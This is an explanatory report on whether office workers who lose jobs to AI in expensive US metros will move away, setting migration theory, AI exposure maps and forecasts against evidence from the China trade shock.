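# Will AI job losses in expensive US cities make workers move when trade shocks did not?

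## What would make a worker leave an expensive city after losing a job?

Between the 1990s and 2007, imports from China grew quickly and many American factory towns lost much of their manufacturing work, a loss economists call the China shock. Economists had expected the people who lost factory jobs to move to places with more work, but most stayed. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do many of the tasks of programmers, analysts and other well-paid office workers, who cluster in expensive metropolitan areas such as San Jose, San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Washington. Will these workers leave if employers there stop needing them?

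A programmer who loses a job in San Jose has a reason to leave, because housing there costs far more than a furniture maker in North Carolina ever paid. But moving may not help the programmer find work, since employers elsewhere may have adopted the same AI software.

Workers threatened by AI are now often compared with factory workers hurt by trade. *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) describes an index by Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, who mapped the jobs most vulnerable to AI across 784 occupations. Chakravorti counts 9.3 million vulnerable American jobs and projects about $200 billion in lost income, or $1.5 trillion in an extreme case. He estimates that fourteen "knowledge-driven" metros, including San Jose, Seattle, Boston and Raleigh-Durham, face 3.6 times the job loss of traditional manufacturing areas. He calls these metros the "wired belt",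 after the Rust Belt of closed factories.

Chakravorti's total of 9.3 million describes what might happen. AI exposure is the share of a job's tasks, or of a place's work, that AI could do or greatly speed up. Displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work. Displacement is still much smaller than exposure. Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, linked about 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, well under 1% of Chakravorti's total. That count is an imprecise measure of displacement. Angelo notes that some of the cuts came at companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which wanted the money for AI infrastructure. The count also leaves out jobs that employers decide not to fill.

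Exposure can also come with more hiring. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to help American businesses grow, as cheap Chinese parts once did. Even if he is right about the country as a whole, a company that expands in Texas does little for a jobless analyst in Seattle unless the analyst or the company moves.

### What economists expected

Researchers usually study local job loss by commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. Gross migration counts all moves in and out, while net migration is arrivals minus departures. According to the University of Arizona's *Which States Are Americans Choosing in 2024?* (2026), California took in 406,873 people from other states in 2024 and lost 661,205, a net loss of about 254,000 out of more than a million moves. California lost more people to other states than any other state did,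 but it was also the third most popular destination.

In a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Russ and Shambaugh recall that many economists thought American labor markets were flexible enough for a region to lose people, on net, after a bad shock until unemployment rates evened out. They cite Blanchard and Katz's *Regional Evolutions* (1992), which became the standard account of how a place recovers.

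When a state loses jobs relative to the rest of the country, its unemployment rate can return to normal because lower wages attract new employers, because jobless people stop looking for work, or because they leave. To find out which of these happens, Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz studied the American states over about forty years. They traced what followed an unexpected drop in a state's employment, using data on employment, unemployment and labor force participation up to 1990.

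They found that a state that loses jobs recovers "because workers leave the state". For each job lost in the first year, unemployment rises by 0.3 workers, 0.05 workers drop out of the labor force, and a net 0.65 move away. An initial 1% fall in employment grows to about 2% after four years, then settles near 1.3%. Unemployment returns to normal after five to seven years, and by then migration accounts for the entire loss of employment.

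Their model explains why the jobs need not come back. Low wages draw employers in and drive workers out, so the result depends on who moves faster. In the simplest version of the model, a one-unit fall in the demand for labor lowers employment in the long run by

> b / (a + d·b)

where b is how strongly workers respond to wages when they decide whether to move, a is how strongly employers respond, and d is how far wages must fall for existing employers to take on more people. If workers never move (b = 0), the long-run loss is zero: wages stay low until enough employers have arrived. If employers never move (a = 0), departures have to do all the adjusting.

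Blanchard and Katz give the example of Lowell, Massachusetts, home of the computer maker Wang. Demand for minicomputers had collapsed, and local unemployment averaged 9.7% in 1991. A microcomputer firm could have hired skilled workers there at lower wages, but only if it arrived before they had to leave. In the state data, wages fell and took about ten years to recover, yet job creation responded weakly, and employers mostly did not arrive in time. Workers seemed to react more to unemployment than to pay, because local house prices also fell and offset some of the lost pay.

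The basic pattern is fairly solid, but it has limits as a guide to San Jose today. Blanchard and Katz checked it against changes in military contracts and in national demand for each state's industries, and unemployment responded in much the same way, though the estimates were less precise. But their data are by state, so a programmer who leaves San Jose for Sacramento doesn't count as having moved. The economist Robert Hall, commenting on the paper, also pointed out that "the longer run is pretty long", and someone with rent due next month can't wait five to seven years for unemployment to return to normal.

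A more serious limitation is that the paper doesn't count how many people moved after a shock. It infers net migration from what was left over after accounting for the unemployed and those who had stopped looking for work. The 0.65 could equally be workers who left or workers from other states who would have come but didn't.

### The decision to move

The old expectation rests on the idea of spatial equilibrium, in which wages, housing costs and amenities such as weather and schools balance so that nobody gains by moving. San Francisco's high wages and mild weather attract many people, and because land is scarce, they bid up housing prices until the next person to arrive would be no better off there than in Houston. Blanchard and Katz left scarce land out of their model to keep it simple, but said it might matter more for cities than for states.

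A layoff upsets the balance for one household, which still pays a San Francisco rent and no longer earns a San Francisco wage. Whether it should go comes down to a comparison:

> Move if Σ [ (p′·w′ − h′ + v′) − (p·w − h + v) ] > C

Here p is the chance of having a job, w is the wage it would pay, h is the cost of housing and v is the value of amenities to the worker, all per year. Primed letters refer to the new place and unprimed letters to the current one. Σ sums the difference over all the years the move would affect. C is everything the worker gives up by relocating, including money, time, family, friends and familiarity. A worker moves if the expected gain over those years is larger than C.

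An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. An analyst in San Francisco earns $150,000 and pays $42,000 a year for housing, which leaves $108,000. Similar work in Columbus, Ohio, pays $100,000 and housing costs $20,000, so even a guaranteed job there would leave only $80,000, and the analyst stays. After a layoff, the analyst's chance of being in comparable work in San Francisco drops to 60%, which lowers the expected wage there to $90,000, or $48,000 after housing. If the chance of a job in Columbus is 80%, the figure there is $60,000. Moving is then worth $12,000 a year, less whatever the analyst would pay to keep the ocean and the restaurants. Over ten years that might come to $80,000 or $100,000, which is probably enough to make a single 26-year-old renter move but may be far too little for a parent whose partner has a good job in the city.

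The example so far assumes a local shock. If AI reduces the chance of a job in Columbus to 60% as well, Columbus offers $40,000 after housing, compared with $48,000 in San Francisco, and the worker no longer gains by leaving. This is the most obvious way AI could differ from a plant closure, because a worker can't escape a shock by moving if it has also hit the destination.

If the chance of a job falls to 40% in both cities, the analyst is left with $18,000 in San Francisco and $20,000 in Columbus. Moving pays again, if only slightly, even though the shock is the same in both places. As jobs become harder to get, the extra wage in an expensive city is worth less, but the extra rent stays the same for as long as landlords can charge it. If rents there fall along with employment, the incentive to move weakens or disappears.

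The rule leaves things out. It ignores unemployment benefits, and it treats a couple as one person with one career. It also assumes that the worker can afford to wait for the better option. Blanchard and Katz raise the possibility that people without savings leave too soon, because they cannot borrow enough to sit out a slump. A lack of money may just as well keep someone from paying for the move. Still, the rule is useful for sorting out what one would need to know:

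| Part of the rule | The question it leads to |
|---|---|
| Chance of a job, here and there (p, p′) | How does the map of AI exposure differ from the map of import competition? |
| Moving cost (C) | What does moving cost, and who moves anyway? |
| Chance and pay of other work (p′·w′) | Could displaced workers find better work somewhere else? |
| Housing cost (h, h′) | Do high housing costs push workers out or hold them in place? |
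| The tie between a wage and a place (w, w′) | What does remote work change? |

Imports, industrial robots and earlier slumps in expensive cities each changed several terms of the inequality at once, so they test it as a whole. Whatever is now happening in the most exposed metros will also change several terms at once.

### Americans move less than they did

Workers who lose jobs to AI will decide whether to leave at a time when Americans move much less often than they once did. In the Current Population Survey, which has the longest record, 20.2% of people in 1948 had moved within the past year. The rate was 9.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021, according to the Census Bureau's *Pandemic Did Not Disrupt Decline in Rate of People Moving* (2022).

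The 2024 Census figure of 11% comes from a different survey, the American Community Survey, which gives higher rates, so it does not show a recovery. In that survey, the share who moved fell from 13.7% in 2019 to 11.3% in 2023, according to Mortgage Professional America's *Americans faced higher housing costs as fewer moved or married in 2024*. News reports often mix the two series. Axios' *Fewer people are moving* (2025) described the 11% as the lowest in data going back to 1948, although the older survey had dropped below 11% by 2020. A study by the moving marketplace HireAHelper, reported in Fox Business' *Americans staying put*, gives a figure of 7.8% for 2023. All of these sources show the rate falling, though they put it at different levels.

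Most moves have little to do with escaping a bad labor market. In 2021 more than half of movers stayed within the same county, and fewer than a fifth changed state. Nearly half gave a housing-related reason for moving, while family came second and jobs third. Moves between counties, the kind that matters here, have declined less than local moves. Even so, the share of people making them fell by about two-fifths, from 6.4% in 1948 to 3.9% in 2016, according to the Census Bureau's *United States Mover Rate at a New Record Low* (2017).

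Part of the decline in moving came after the period that Blanchard and Katz studied. In 1988, near the end of their data, 35.2% of renters and 9.5% of homeowners moved within a year. By 2016, those rates had fallen to 22.9% and 5.0%, according to the Census Bureau. Renters also expect to move less than they used to, even though they have no low-rate mortgage to give up. In New York Fed surveys, renters' average estimate of their chance of moving within three years fell by 20 percentage points between 2014 and 2026, partly because buying a home had become harder.

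In *Geographic Immobility in the United States*, Ellis, Fiorio and Foster (2025) used federal tax records to show that at least 62% of people at every age had never moved between states, even among those who had been teenagers or young adults in 2001. People who are content with their job and city have no reason to leave, so low mobility doesn't prove that people are stuck. But anyone who forecasts a mass departure has to explain why displaced office workers would behave so differently from most other Americans.

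### Leaving, staying away and shrinking

Claims that people are "fleeing" a city tend to mix up three outcomes: displaced workers leaving, fewer newcomers arriving, and the metro's population falling. Any of these can happen without the others, and only the first shows whether workers move when they lose their jobs.

Net migration alone can't show whether displaced workers have left a city. A metro of one million people might gain 50,000 from the rest of the country each year and lose 50,000 to it. If employers stop hiring graduates and arrivals drop to 40,000, the metro has a net loss of 10,000 people a year even though no more people leave than before. Every displaced worker may still be there, looking for a job. In another metro, 10,000 displaced workers might leave and 10,000 nurses and electricians move into their apartments. Net migration is then zero, even though the displaced workers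 moved as the old theory predicted. To tell these cases apart, researchers need at least separate counts of arrivals and departures, and preferably records that follow the same people before and after they lose their jobs.

Arrivals may well fall before departures rise, because weak hiring is enough to reduce them and nobody has to give anything up. The Harvard Joint Center for Housing Studies reports that American employment grew by only 116,000 in 2025, after a gain of 1.5 million in 2024, and that graduates without a job are less likely to move to a new region. Such a slump keeps newcomers out of San Francisco and, by the same logic, gives people already there fewer places to go.

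Total population is an even poorer guide, since births, deaths and immigration from abroad also change it. Net international migration fell in 90% of American counties between 2024 and 2025 and rose in none, according to the Census Bureau's *International Migration Remained Flat in the 10% of Counties* (2026). Every state still received more people from abroad than it lost, but the net gain was smaller than the year before. Population growth in metros that rely on immigration, including several of the expensive coastal ones, could therefore slow sharply even if no displaced programmers had left.

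## How does the map of AI exposure differ from the map of import competition?

How much a laid-off analyst could gain by moving depends partly on how unevenly the shock falls across the country. Chinese imports severely damaged some factory areas but barely affected most others. AI exposure is highest in metros such as San Jose, Seattle and Washington, but it is substantial in almost every metro. Forecasters disagree about whether the most exposed metros will also lose the most jobs.

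### How researchers draw the two maps

Economists can't trace each lost factory job to a particular shipment, so they infer how hard imports hit a place from what people there were making:

> Import exposure = Σ (share of local workers in industry i) × (national growth of Chinese imports in industry i)

Studies of import competition usually measure import growth relative to the size of the industry, because a billion dollars of imports does more damage to a small industry, such as shoes, than to a large one, such as cars.

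For AI, researchers rate occupations instead of industries, since a bank and a hospital both employ accountants:

> AI exposure = Σ (share of local workers in occupation o) × (share of that occupation's tasks that AI can do)

*AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* uses Abilene, Texas, to show how Digital Planet, the Tufts University group behind Chakravorti's index, calculates a city's AI exposure. The group multiplies each occupation's exposure score by the number of people in Abilene who work in it. Chief executives score 0.63, a blend of three academic ratings, and Abilene has 50 of them, so they add 31.5 to the city's total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, which the group divides by Abilene's 63,940 workers to get an exposure of 0.50.

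Two invented metros show why AI exposure varies less from metro to metro than import competition does. Millford is a factory town and Bayview is an expensive office city. In this example, imports of toys and furniture grow by 50% of the industry's output and no other imports grow.

| | Millford | Bayview |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in toy and furniture factories | 20% | 1% |
| **Import exposure** | **10 points** | **0.5 points** |
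| Programmers and analysts (AI can do 80% of tasks) | 2% | 12% |
| Other office, sales and teaching jobs (50% of tasks) | 38% | 45% |
| Hands-on jobs (15% of tasks) | 60% | 43% |
| **AI exposure** | **30%** | **39%** |

Millford is 20 times as exposed to imports as Bayview, while Bayview is only 1.3 times as exposed to AI as Millford. Most industries have an import score of zero, so a place with none of the affected factories has no import exposure. Hardly any occupation has an AI score of zero, because even plumbers have tasks AI could help with, such as writing invoices. Every town also has bookkeepers, teachers and receptionists, so the mix of occupations varies less from place to place than the number of factories competing with imports.

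This flatness depends on the assumption, which may be wrong, that job losses follow the average share of tasks AI can do. If employers instead cut only the jobs in which AI can do nearly everything, and other workers keep their jobs with different duties, then only the programmers and analysts are at risk. They make up 12% of workers in Bayview and 2% in Millford, so Bayview is six times as exposed. That is much closer to the pattern of the China shock. Nobody yet knows how much of a job AI must be able to do before the employer stops needing a person.

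### Where AI exposure is highest

San Jose is at or near the top of every list of AI exposure. According to the Brookings Institution's *The geography of generative AI’s workforce impacts will likely differ* (2025), 43% of workers in San Jose could see AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington also rank high. Toledo and Fort Wayne, two Midwestern manufacturing cities, rank low, so the places that earlier automation hit hardest are now among the least exposed. The share is 35% in metropolitan areas as a whole and 30% outside them. The gap is wider within California, where the share ranges from 42.8% in Santa Clara County, which contains San Jose, to 26.7% in rural Mono County.

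Researchers at Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, scored 386 metros in 2026. They took ratings of almost 2,900 workplace skills, worked out what share of the skills in each sector AI could largely take over, and weighted the sectors by their share of each metro's job postings. Scores run from about 40 to 60:

| Most exposed metros | Score | Least exposed metros | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
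| San Jose | 59 | Homosassa Springs, Florida | about 40 |
| Seattle | 57 | Gettysburg, Pennsylvania | about 40 |
| Washington | 54 | Gadsden, Alabama | about 41 |
| San Francisco | 53 | Kankakee, Illinois | about 41 |
| Austin | 52 | Williamsport, Pennsylvania | about 41 |

The average score is 44, so the typical metro is much closer to Gettysburg than to San Jose. Expensive metros are overrepresented at the top, but other metros also score high. New York scores only about 49, the same as Huntsville, Alabama, where many people work in aerospace and defense. Lexington Park, Maryland, which has a naval air station, scores about as high as Los Angeles.

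A map of AI exposure based on job postings can be misleading. If software companies in San Jose stop hiring, their postings disappear and San Jose looks less exposed, even though the programmers who still have jobs there are more likely than before to lose them.

Both of these maps show what AI could do. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) instead measures what people already do with Anthropic's Claude model, counting a use twice as heavily if Claude completed the task with little human input. The resulting scores are much lower, from 13% to 17% in places such as Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington area, and from 10% to 11% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. New York County, San Francisco County, Santa Clara County and King County (Seattle) are again among the most exposed counties, so the ranking doesn't depend much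 on whether one measures potential or actual use. However, the data cover only one company's model, and the paper also applies national figures for each occupation to local employment, so it doesn't measure whether paralegals in Seattle use Claude more than paralegals in Reno.

The 2025 Brookings map has a different weakness because it relies on outdated task ratings. Tyna Eloundou and co-authors had human experts and an early version of GPT-4 rate whether an AI model, perhaps with some extra software, could at least halve the time a task takes. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4 and can now carry out long tasks as agents, so these ratings are now a historical baseline.

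Better AI raises exposure everywhere, but the relative differences between metros may barely change. If AI improves until it can do 95% of the tasks of programmers and analysts, 85% of those in other office jobs and 20% of those in hands-on jobs, exposure in the invented metros rises from 30% to 46% in Millford and from 39% to 58% in Bayview. Bayview is still about 1.3 times as exposed as Millford. The old ratings probably understate how much work AI can do, but they may still be a fair guide to which metros are most exposed.

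### The case that AI will do less damage

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), another Washington think tank, compared the two shocks in 2026. According to EIG's *AI versus the China Shock*, the ten commuting zones most exposed to Chinese imports had about 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone. The next 40 had 3.2 times the average, and the 50 after those had 2.1 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average.

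EIG measured import growth between 1991 and 2007 as a share of each industry's output. Imports rose by 77 percentage points in footwear, 70 in toys and sporting goods and 54 in computers and related equipment. But 82% of American workers were in industries with no measured increase, and another 14% were in industries with an increase below 15 points. EIG treated the remaining 5% or so, about 6 million people who all worked in manufacturing, as the workers hit by the China shock.

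Choosing the equivalent group for AI is harder, because there is no evidence about how exposed a job must be before it is at risk. EIG therefore tried several cutoffs, using the Eloundou ratings. Workers for whom AI could do at least 90% of tasks make up less than 1% of the workforce, and lowering the cutoff to half of tasks raises the share to about a quarter.

Wherever EIG drew the line, the workers exposed to AI were better educated and better paid:

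| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | AI could do at least half of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High school or less | a majority | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the top third of earners | about a third | 43% |

Americans' rising education since the early 1990s explains only part of the gap. Workers exposed to imports were 10.4 percentage points more likely than the workforce of their time to have no more than a high school education, while workers exposed to AI are 13.7 to 24.1 points less likely, depending on the cutoff.

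EIG concludes from these differences that AI should do less damage. Well-paid workers coped well even with the China shock. Over the following 16 years, low-wage manufacturing workers in the most exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial pay compared with similar workers in less exposed industries. The best-paid third lost essentially nothing because they moved to other companies and industries in time. Places with more educated workers also tend to recover better.

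The even spread should help too. Layoffs and closures eliminate roughly 30 million American jobs every year, and most of the workers find new ones. A loss of one or two million jobs would be hard to notice if it were spread evenly across the country. When it falls on a few towns, the shops and restaurants there lose customers, and the Federal Reserve can't cut interest rates for those towns alone.

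However, well-paid workers in the 2000s moved into jobs that imports didn't threaten. An engineer at a furniture company, for example, could move to a software company or a bank. AI now threatens those jobs, so how well-paid workers fared during the China shock may be a poor guide to how they will fare now.

During the China shock, an engineer at a furniture company could take a job at a software company or a bank. AI now threatens those jobs, so how such workers fared then may be a poor guide to how they will fare now.

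EIG also sets out two ways in which its conclusion could be wrong:

- **AI could arrive much faster than imports did.** If AI agents become as capable as their makers suggest, an employer might replace an office worker simply by installing one.
- **AI could displace far more people.** On EIG's broadest definition, 27% of workers are exposed, more than five times the share that imports hit hard. If most of them lost their jobs quickly, their lost spending would cost other people their jobs too.

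EIG thinks both are unlikely. It argues that AI on that scale needs data centers, which take years to build and already face local opposition. It also argues that the Federal Reserve could fight a nationwide slump more easily than a local one, and that such capable AI would bring rapid economic growth, which creates demand for other workers. The time needed to build data centers is a reasonable argument against a sudden shock, but not against a large one that takes ten years. The argument about the Federal Reserve is weaker, because lower interest rates can get people spending again but can't make an employer hire an analyst if AI does the analysis more cheaply. EIG accepts that comparisons with the China shock would be pointless if AI suddenly transformed the labor market.

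### The case that expensive metros will lose the most

Digital Planet went beyond mapping exposure and estimated how many jobs each place would lose. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, which it published in March 2026, gives Chakravorti's figure of 9.3 million vulnerable jobs, out of 151 million, as the middle estimate for the next two to five years. The range is 2.7 to 19.5 million. The middle estimate of lost income is $757 billion a year; the $200 billion that Angelo reported is the low end of that estimate's range. San Jose ranks first among metros, with 9.9% of jobs at risk, according to Tufts's Fletcher School, which houses Digital Planet. Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh also rank high.

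To get from exposure to job losses, Digital Planet made a chain of assumptions:

1. The researchers used records of what people do with Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to rank tasks by how far AI has already automated them. They assumed that the most automated tasks are 25% automated today.
2. They moved every task forward by the same distance along an S-shaped curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and levels off.
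3. They converted lost tasks into lost jobs with a formula that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to past decades of American employment.
4. They reduced the losses in physical jobs, in some cases to zero. They also set the loss for legislators to zero, on the ground that market forces don't determine how many there are.
5. They applied one national rate of loss per occupation to every metro.

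The second step matters most. The researchers chose a distance of 5, which raises the odds that AI automates a task by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated becomes 94% automated. With a distance of 3, the 1% task would reach only 17%. The researchers say the distance doesn't correspond to any number of years, so the forecast of "two to five years" doesn't come from the curve.

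The 9.3 million total is therefore closer to a scenario than a prediction. The ranking of metros is probably more reliable, since a longer or shorter step would change the losses in all of them. But Digital Planet deliberately left out any jobs that AI creates, which probably makes San Jose and San Francisco look worse than they should, because so many AI companies are there.

Even with these assumptions, the losses are far more evenly spread than those from imports:

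| Measure | Hardest-hit place or places | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, 1991–2007 (EIG) | Top ten commuting zones | Average zone | 5.8 |
| Tasks AI could do (EIG) | Top ten commuting zones | Average zone | 1.2 |
| Tasks AI could change (Brookings) | San Jose, 43% | All metropolitan areas, 35% | 1.2 |
| Skills in job postings (Indeed Hiring Lab) | San Jose, 59 | Average metro, 44 | 1.3 |
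| Jobs at risk (Digital Planet) | San Jose, 9.9% | All jobs covered, 6.2% | 1.6 |

Digital Planet projects that New York would lose more than 600,000 of its about 9 million jobs, or roughly 7%. That rate is barely above average, and New York tops the list of total losses mainly because it is so big.

AI job losses would be evenly spread but still large. EIG cites estimates that the China shock eliminated one to two million jobs, or roughly 1% to 2% of the total at the time. If losses were proportional to exposure, the ten hardest-hit zones lost roughly 5% to 10% of their jobs. San Jose's 9.9% loss from AI would be at the upper end of that range. The two shocks would differ most in the rest of the country, where imports had little effect on many places but the average place would lose 6% of its jobs to AI.

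### Will the expensive metros lose jobs at all?

Newmark, a commercial property broker, expects nearly the opposite of what Digital Planet does. The developer Daniel Kaufman (2026), in *AI Will Not Empty Every Office. It Will Empty the Cheap Seats*, describes the results of Newmark's December model, which covers 50 office markets. AI reduces office employment in 39 of them, raises it in seven and makes little difference in four. The gains go to expensive metros and the largest losses to cheaper ones:

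| Metro | Effect of AI on office jobs by 2030 |
|---|---|
| San Jose | +3.7% |
| San Francisco | +3.5% |
| Seattle | +2.5% |
| New York | +1.9% |
| San Antonio | −5.9% |
| Orlando | −5.9% |
| Memphis | −6.5% |
| Oklahoma City | −6.8% |
| Columbia, South Carolina | −7.0% |

Digital Planet puts San Antonio and Orlando among the least affected large metros. Newmark's findings contradict this partly because Newmark looks only at office jobs, while Digital Planet divides losses by all jobs. A metro with few office workers can lose a large share of them and still lose only a small share of its total jobs.

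The rest comes from a disagreement about well-paid workers. Digital Planet assumes that programmers in San Jose and San Antonio will lose their jobs to AI at the same rate. Newmark treats high office wages in a metro as a sign that skilled workers are scarce there, and assumes that AI will assist them more often than replace them. It expects AI to take over much of the records and processing work that companies spent years moving to cheaper metros.

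Newmark's national report *AI and the Future of Office* (April 2026) argues that entry-level and back-office jobs are easier to automate than jobs that depend on skill and relationships. But employers also save more by cutting a job that pays high wages. The gains in San Jose and San Francisco follow at least partly from Newmark's assumption about wages, so they can't count as evidence for it. Newmark also earns money from leasing offices, which gives it a reason to be hopeful about the most valuable markets.

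Even if AI mostly assists programmers, companies could need more or fewer of them, depending on how much more software customers buy as it gets cheaper. Suppose AI doubles what each programmer can produce. Companies would then need 25% more programmers if customers bought two and a half times as much software, but 25% fewer if they bought only one and a half times as much. Digital Planet expects companies to need fewer, and points out that the jobs AI assists most also have the highest projected losses. But it based its estimates of both assistance and job losses partly on records of how people use Claude, so some of that correlation comes from the shared data.

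Demand for offices partly supports Newmark's view of the expensive hubs. In *AI is now nearly half of US tech office demand*, Dina (2026) reported in July that AI companies account for 46% of the office space American technology companies are looking for, and that one San Francisco district has a quarter of that demand. The figures come from the property software company VTS. Companies don't usually look for offices unless they plan to hire, but they may lease space years before they fill it. Office demand also doesn't measure the jobs that other employers are cutting.

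Both forecasts could be partly right, because Digital Planet counts only losses and Newmark also counts gains. San Jose could lose thousands of junior programming and analyst jobs while AI companies hire even more people with different skills. Total employment would rise, but the displaced workers would still have to decide whether to leave.

If Newmark is right about the cheaper metros, though, many of the people AI displaces won't live in expensive cities. A records clerk who loses a job in Memphis would already be living somewhere cheap, like the furniture worker of 2005, and the places with better prospects would cost much more to live in.

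## Did people stay where they were when imports cost them their jobs?

Most people stayed. Commuting zones that lost many factory jobs to Chinese imports did not clearly lose population, and their factory workers became less likely to take a job in another zone. Some groups, including college graduates and immigrants, moved more readily. The most detailed study leaves out San Jose, which imports also hit hard.

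### The first evidence

In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States between 1990 and 2007. If imports caused job losses, then among zones that started with the same share of workers in factories, those that made toys, shoes or furniture should have lost more manufacturing jobs than those that made goods China exported less of.

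A simple comparison could mislead, because imports also rise when Americans want more of a product, and American factories that make it may then be hiring too. The three economists therefore predicted each zone's import growth from China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan. Economists call this kind of measure an instrument. If imports of Chinese toys rose in both Germany and America, the likely cause was cheaper production in China rather than a change in American tastes. The method works less well where demand rose in all rich countries at once, as it may have for computers. When the economists removed computers from the data, the estimated damage grew, so this flaw probably leads the method to understate the damage.

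They compared a zone more exposed to imports than three-quarters of all zones with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2000 and 2007, the first lost 4.5% more of its manufacturing jobs. The share of its adults with a job fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and weekly pay fell by 0.8% more. Zones that later faced more import growth had not tended to lose more manufacturing jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, so they were not simply continuing an old decline.

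"The China Syndrome" found that import competition did not significantly change local populations. This fits the paper's other results. If workers had moved freely, the damage would have spread across the country, and comparing places would have shown little difference. Many people who stayed turned to public benefits. In hard-hit areas, federal disability payments per person rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from the program for workers who lose their jobs to trade.

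This is weaker evidence that people stayed put than later accounts often suggest. A change too small to detect could still be real. The data also end in 2007, which may be too early to capture the full response, since Blanchard and Katz had found that recovery through migration takes five to seven years. And we can't tell from a zone's population whether the people who lost their jobs were the ones who stayed.

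### Following workers for nineteen years

In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) dealt with these problems by following individuals. They linked the earnings records that employers file for unemployment insurance to census and tax data, and traced nearly all private-sector workers aged 18 to 64 in 43 states from 2000 to 2019.

They express their results per standard deviation of exposure, which is a typical gap between places in how hard imports hit them. They count jobs per 100 people of working age who lived in the zone in 2000:

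| Effect of one standard deviation of exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Manufacturing employed 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so a loss of 1.4 points means about one factory job in seven disappeared. Other jobs replaced only part of this loss during the first decade, then grew so fast that hard-hit zones ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had. Yet the employment rate stayed about one point lower.

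These results are consistent because the population also grew. For example, if a town with 1,000 working-age adults and 700 jobs gains 50 adults and 21 jobs, its employment rate falls from 70% to 68.7%.

The figures for 2019 are less certain than those for 2010. The margin of error on the one-point drop in the employment rate is about 1.2 points, so hard-hit zones may have recovered fully by then. The gain of 2.1 jobs is only just distinguishable from zero. The loss of manufacturing jobs is much more certain.

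### Fewer people left, and fewer arrived

Autor and colleagues found that harder-hit zones lost fewer workers to jobs elsewhere, the opposite of what the old theory predicted. Within two years, for each standard deviation of exposure, 0.4 to 0.6 fewer workers per 100 working-age residents had left for jobs in other zones. The gap lasted for about a decade and then narrowed to 0.3 by 2019.

Arrivals fell even more. After a decade, hard-hit zones had taken in about one fewer worker from other zones per 100 residents, and in 2019 the shortfall was still 0.6. Migration therefore reduced the workforce in these places, but only because fewer workers moved in.

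By 2019, hard-hit zones had lost a net of about 0.2 workers to other zones for each manufacturing job lost, well below Blanchard and Katz's estimate of 0.65 workers for each job a state loses. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first covers factory jobs in zones and the second covers all jobs in states. The newer data also suggest that the 0.65 may have included many workers who would otherwise have moved in, as well as workers who left.

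The pattern is clearest for factory workers. Autor and colleagues looked separately at everyone who worked in manufacturing in 2000. For each standard deviation of exposure, by 2019:

- 1.2 percentage points fewer still worked in manufacturing in the same zone;
- 1.6 points fewer worked in a different zone;
- 2.5 points more worked outside manufacturing in the same zone.

Workers therefore usually adjusted by changing industry and staying in the area. This group's employment rate fell by almost one percentage point by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019, though many had worse jobs. Workers who began in the middle third of earners became less likely to reach the top third and more likely to drop to the bottom third. Even those who kept factory jobs in the same zone were less likely to move up.

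Two features of the data may hide some moves. The records show where people work but not where they live, so a laid-off worker who moved in with a parent in another state and found no job there counts as jobless, not as a mover. The figures for factory workers also include people who never lost their jobs, so laid-off workers could have moved away more often while their former colleagues did so much less often, perhaps because imports had also hurt their industry elsewhere and, for example, a furniture company in the next state had stopped recruiting.

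It is odd that departures fell after plant closures instead of staying the same. Autor and colleagues give three possible reasons but say they can't tell from their data which are right. Workers may have lacked the money to move or had family and friends nearby. Public benefits and cheaper housing may have made it easier to stay. Or imports may have hurt the places where these workers would otherwise have gone. The last possibility would matter most for AI, because AI affects almost every metro.

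### How a place can recover when its workers do not

The gain of 2.1 jobs per 100 residents is the sum of several flows of people:

| Source of the change in jobs by 2019 | Jobs per 100 working-age residents in 2000 |
|---|---|
| More people who were under 18 in 2000 took jobs there | +1.7 |
| More adults who had no recorded job in 2000 took jobs there | +1.0 |
| Fewer workers left for jobs in other zones | +0.3 |
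| Fewer workers passed the age of 64 | +0.1 |
| More workers stopped working | −0.4 |
| Fewer workers arrived from jobs in other zones | −0.6 |
| **All jobs** | **+2.1** |

Nearly all the recovery came from people who had not held a job in these places when the shock began. Many of the young entrants were American-born Hispanics, and many of the adults were immigrants taking their first job in the country. Women filled about three-quarters of the additional jobs, and college graduates about nine-tenths.

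Former factory workers filled few of the new jobs outside manufacturing. A net 0.2 workers per 100 residents moved from manufacturing into other work in the same zone, equal to about 6% of the growth in other jobs. More than half of manufacturing's decline came from fewer young people entering it, so much of the loss fell on people who had never held a factory job.

More than half of the job growth was in health care and education, and most of the rest was in shops and restaurants. About 62% of the net gain was in jobs that paid no more, adjusted for inflation, than the bottom third of earners made in 2000. A town could therefore add jobs while a 50-year-old machinist who lived there earned less than before.

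Autor and colleagues suggest one way these towns could support so many new service jobs with fewer factories. As former factory workers there grew old, Social Security and Medicare, the federal programs for retirees, brought in money from outside. Clinics needed staff, and the new workers brought children who needed teachers. Job growth in health care and schools fits this account, but they don't test it directly.

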